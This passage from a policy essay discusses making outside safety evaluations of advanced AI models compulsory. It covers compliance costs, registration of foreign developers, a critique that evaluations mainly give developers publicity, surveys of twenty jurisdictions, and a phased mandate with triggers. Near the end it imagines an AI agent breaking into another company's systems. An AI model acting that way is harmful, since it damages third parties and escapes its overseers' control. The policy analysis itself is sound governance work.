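Compliance costs would weigh more heavily on small developers. A cost of $2 million a year is 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 4% for one earning $50 million. Thomas thinks compliance costs won't protect the largest companies from competition, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. This argument is less convincing for a small company that adapts someone else's open model. A shared fund could give such companies free use of existing tests, and a law could exempt models below a certain size. But size is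 an imperfect guide to danger, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues were unsure whether to treat a model adapted from a frontier system as frontier or fringe.

Foreign developers may be the hardest to reach. Most countries have to govern models built elsewhere, by companies that they "cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes requiring developers to register their most advanced models and penalising businesses that buy unregistered ones, just as employers are penalised for failing to check that a worker has the right to work. A foreign company that wanted customers would then have to register, and the same rule could require it to pay into the evaluation fund.

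Japan already uses its government's buying power in a similar way. Its 2026 guideline on buying generative AI calls for verification before release and again after major updates, though it binds only those who sell to the government. Neither approach covers a developer that uses a dangerous model only internally, and neither can easily stop individuals from downloading an open model. A small country also risks losing access to a useful product if the developer decides that complying isn't worth the effort.

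Countries could avoid repeating one another's evaluations by recognising foreign results, but they would first have to agree on which models to test. Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, ten times the EU's, and Korea also requires that a model be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would normally fall under the strict EU rules but not under Korea's.

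### Do evaluations lend developers credibility without restraining them?

Some people who fear AI doubt that more evaluation is worthwhile. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that outside evaluators mostly give companies free testing and good publicity. Apollo Research's account of how evaluations would reduce risk assumed that regulations would require both outside audits and action after worrying results. The adviser knows of no model that a company has had to block, delay or restrict because of an outside evaluation.

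The essay also objects that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Companies may carry on until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, whereas the author thinks they should have to show that their research won't kill everyone. Britain's institute says its tests are not meant to designate any system as "safe", yet an all-clear on one danger can still reassure people. A commenter who considers the essay overstated similarly says that telling someone unfamiliar with AI that a model can't yet cause a certain catastrophe may leave them too complacent about the next model.

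Other commenters reply that regulations do exist, including the EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, and that evaluators helped bring about some of them. This answers only part of the objection, because neither law makes developers undergo regular outside evaluation. A better reply is that lawmakers can more easily require outside evaluation if trained evaluators and tested methods already exist, because a law then only has to make their use compulsory. One commenter compares this with American drug regulation, which developed over decades before a 1962 law made companies prove that a drug was both safe and effective. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because that law followed a public outcry over a disaster.

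The objection holds for a mandate that requires nothing beyond a report. If nobody can name a result that would delay a release, compulsory evaluation could make companies look more careful without making them so. A law could reduce this risk by stating in advance what happens after a serious finding, and by forbidding companies from advertising an evaluation as proof of safety. It could also put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to argue in writing that its model is safe enough, and have evaluators paid to find flaws in that argument. These measures would still fall short of the ban on superintelligence that the essay advocates.

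### Building capacity first or imposing the duty first

In most of the twenty jurisdictions in the August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues, evaluation still has few consequences of this sort. They counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Only six were in binding law, and only four of those required anyone to carry out an evaluation. Another 23 set up institutes, testing programmes and the like without requiring any evaluations. Britain, Canada, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the EU have all built capacity first and left duties for later.

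Building capacity first means there are people to do the work when a duty arrives, and it helps officials learn what a sensible duty would look like. The risk is that the duty never comes. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has given that body power to act on its findings. A Canadian expert interviewed by the researchers expected no general AI law, because the government's priority is commercial growth. But Britain's institute was created only in November 2023, so the lack of a duty after three years doesn't prove that one won't follow.

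The EU created its main duties before it had many evaluators. Schwab and colleagues describe its AI Office as short of resources for its mandate and warn that developers may end up leading implementation of the EU's code of practice. But these duties have created a reason to pay for evaluation capacity. The AI Office has sought outside help on five kinds of systemic risk, and the European Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027.

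Elsewhere, most attempts to impose duties first have not gone beyond proposals. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would make developers evaluate their models, but none has passed. Korea may be an exception. Schwab and colleagues count one article of its Framework Act as a binding evaluation duty that applies to developers, although they state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU has one.

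The survey records what institutions are allowed to do, not their staffing or the quality of their evaluations, so it can't show whether it works better to build capacity first or impose the duty first. It does show that building capacity doesn't automatically create a duty. A country that builds capacity first would do well to write the later duty into the same law.

### A phased mandate with triggers

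Such a law could begin with registration, as Hadfield suggests. Developers would tell the government how much computing power and data they had used to train each advanced model, which tests they had run, and what they knew about its abilities and risks. They would not have to meet any standard, and the information would stay confidential. Officials would learn about the technology and find out how many developers and models there were, so the staffing calculation could use actual counts instead of assuming eight developers and six releases.

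The later phases would each start when something measurable happened, or on a fixed date if it didn't. The figures here are only illustrative.

| Phase | What is compulsory | What starts the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registration; contributions and evaluation stay voluntary | The common fund raises less than 80% of its budget, a large developer refuses to pay, or two years pass |
| 2 | Contributions as well | Evaluators can cover 75% of the expected work in a risk area, or three more years pass |
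| 3 | Access, and evaluation by an assigned evaluator, in each area that is ready | Repeated evaluations usually agree, or two more years pass |
| 4 | Fixing serious problems before release | |

Contributions come before evaluation because evaluators take years to train. In the earlier example, going from 60 to 128 evaluators took three years, and without a levy the extra 68 might go unfunded until the law required them. Making contributions voluntary at first lets the fund start without waiting for rules on who owes what. The threat of a levy also gives each member a reason to press the others to pay. A developer that wanted its rivals bound by law could withhold its own money to trigger the levy, but if officials checked the figures annually, the fund would lose at most one year's contribution.

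A more serious problem is that developers could interfere with the trigger for compulsory evaluation. If a risk area needs 32 evaluators, the duty begins when 24 are available. A company could delay it by hiring a few of them away, which might well cost less than undergoing evaluation. The fixed date limits how much a company can gain this way. But legislators can move dates, and Schwab and colleagues cite a critic who notes that the EU has repeatedly delayed implementing its AI Act.

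A serious incident could also make the duty start earlier. For example, if an AI agent broke into another company's systems, compulsory cybersecurity evaluations could start within weeks. The same evaluators would probably be investigating the incident, so the law should let them postpone routine work.

If there are still too few evaluators on the fixed date, the fund could assign those available to the most capable models first and publish a list of the models that nobody had evaluated. This would be better than excusing every developer that can't find an evaluator, as the EU's code does. With 60 evaluators in the basic example, the list would cover 102 of the year's 192 evaluations.
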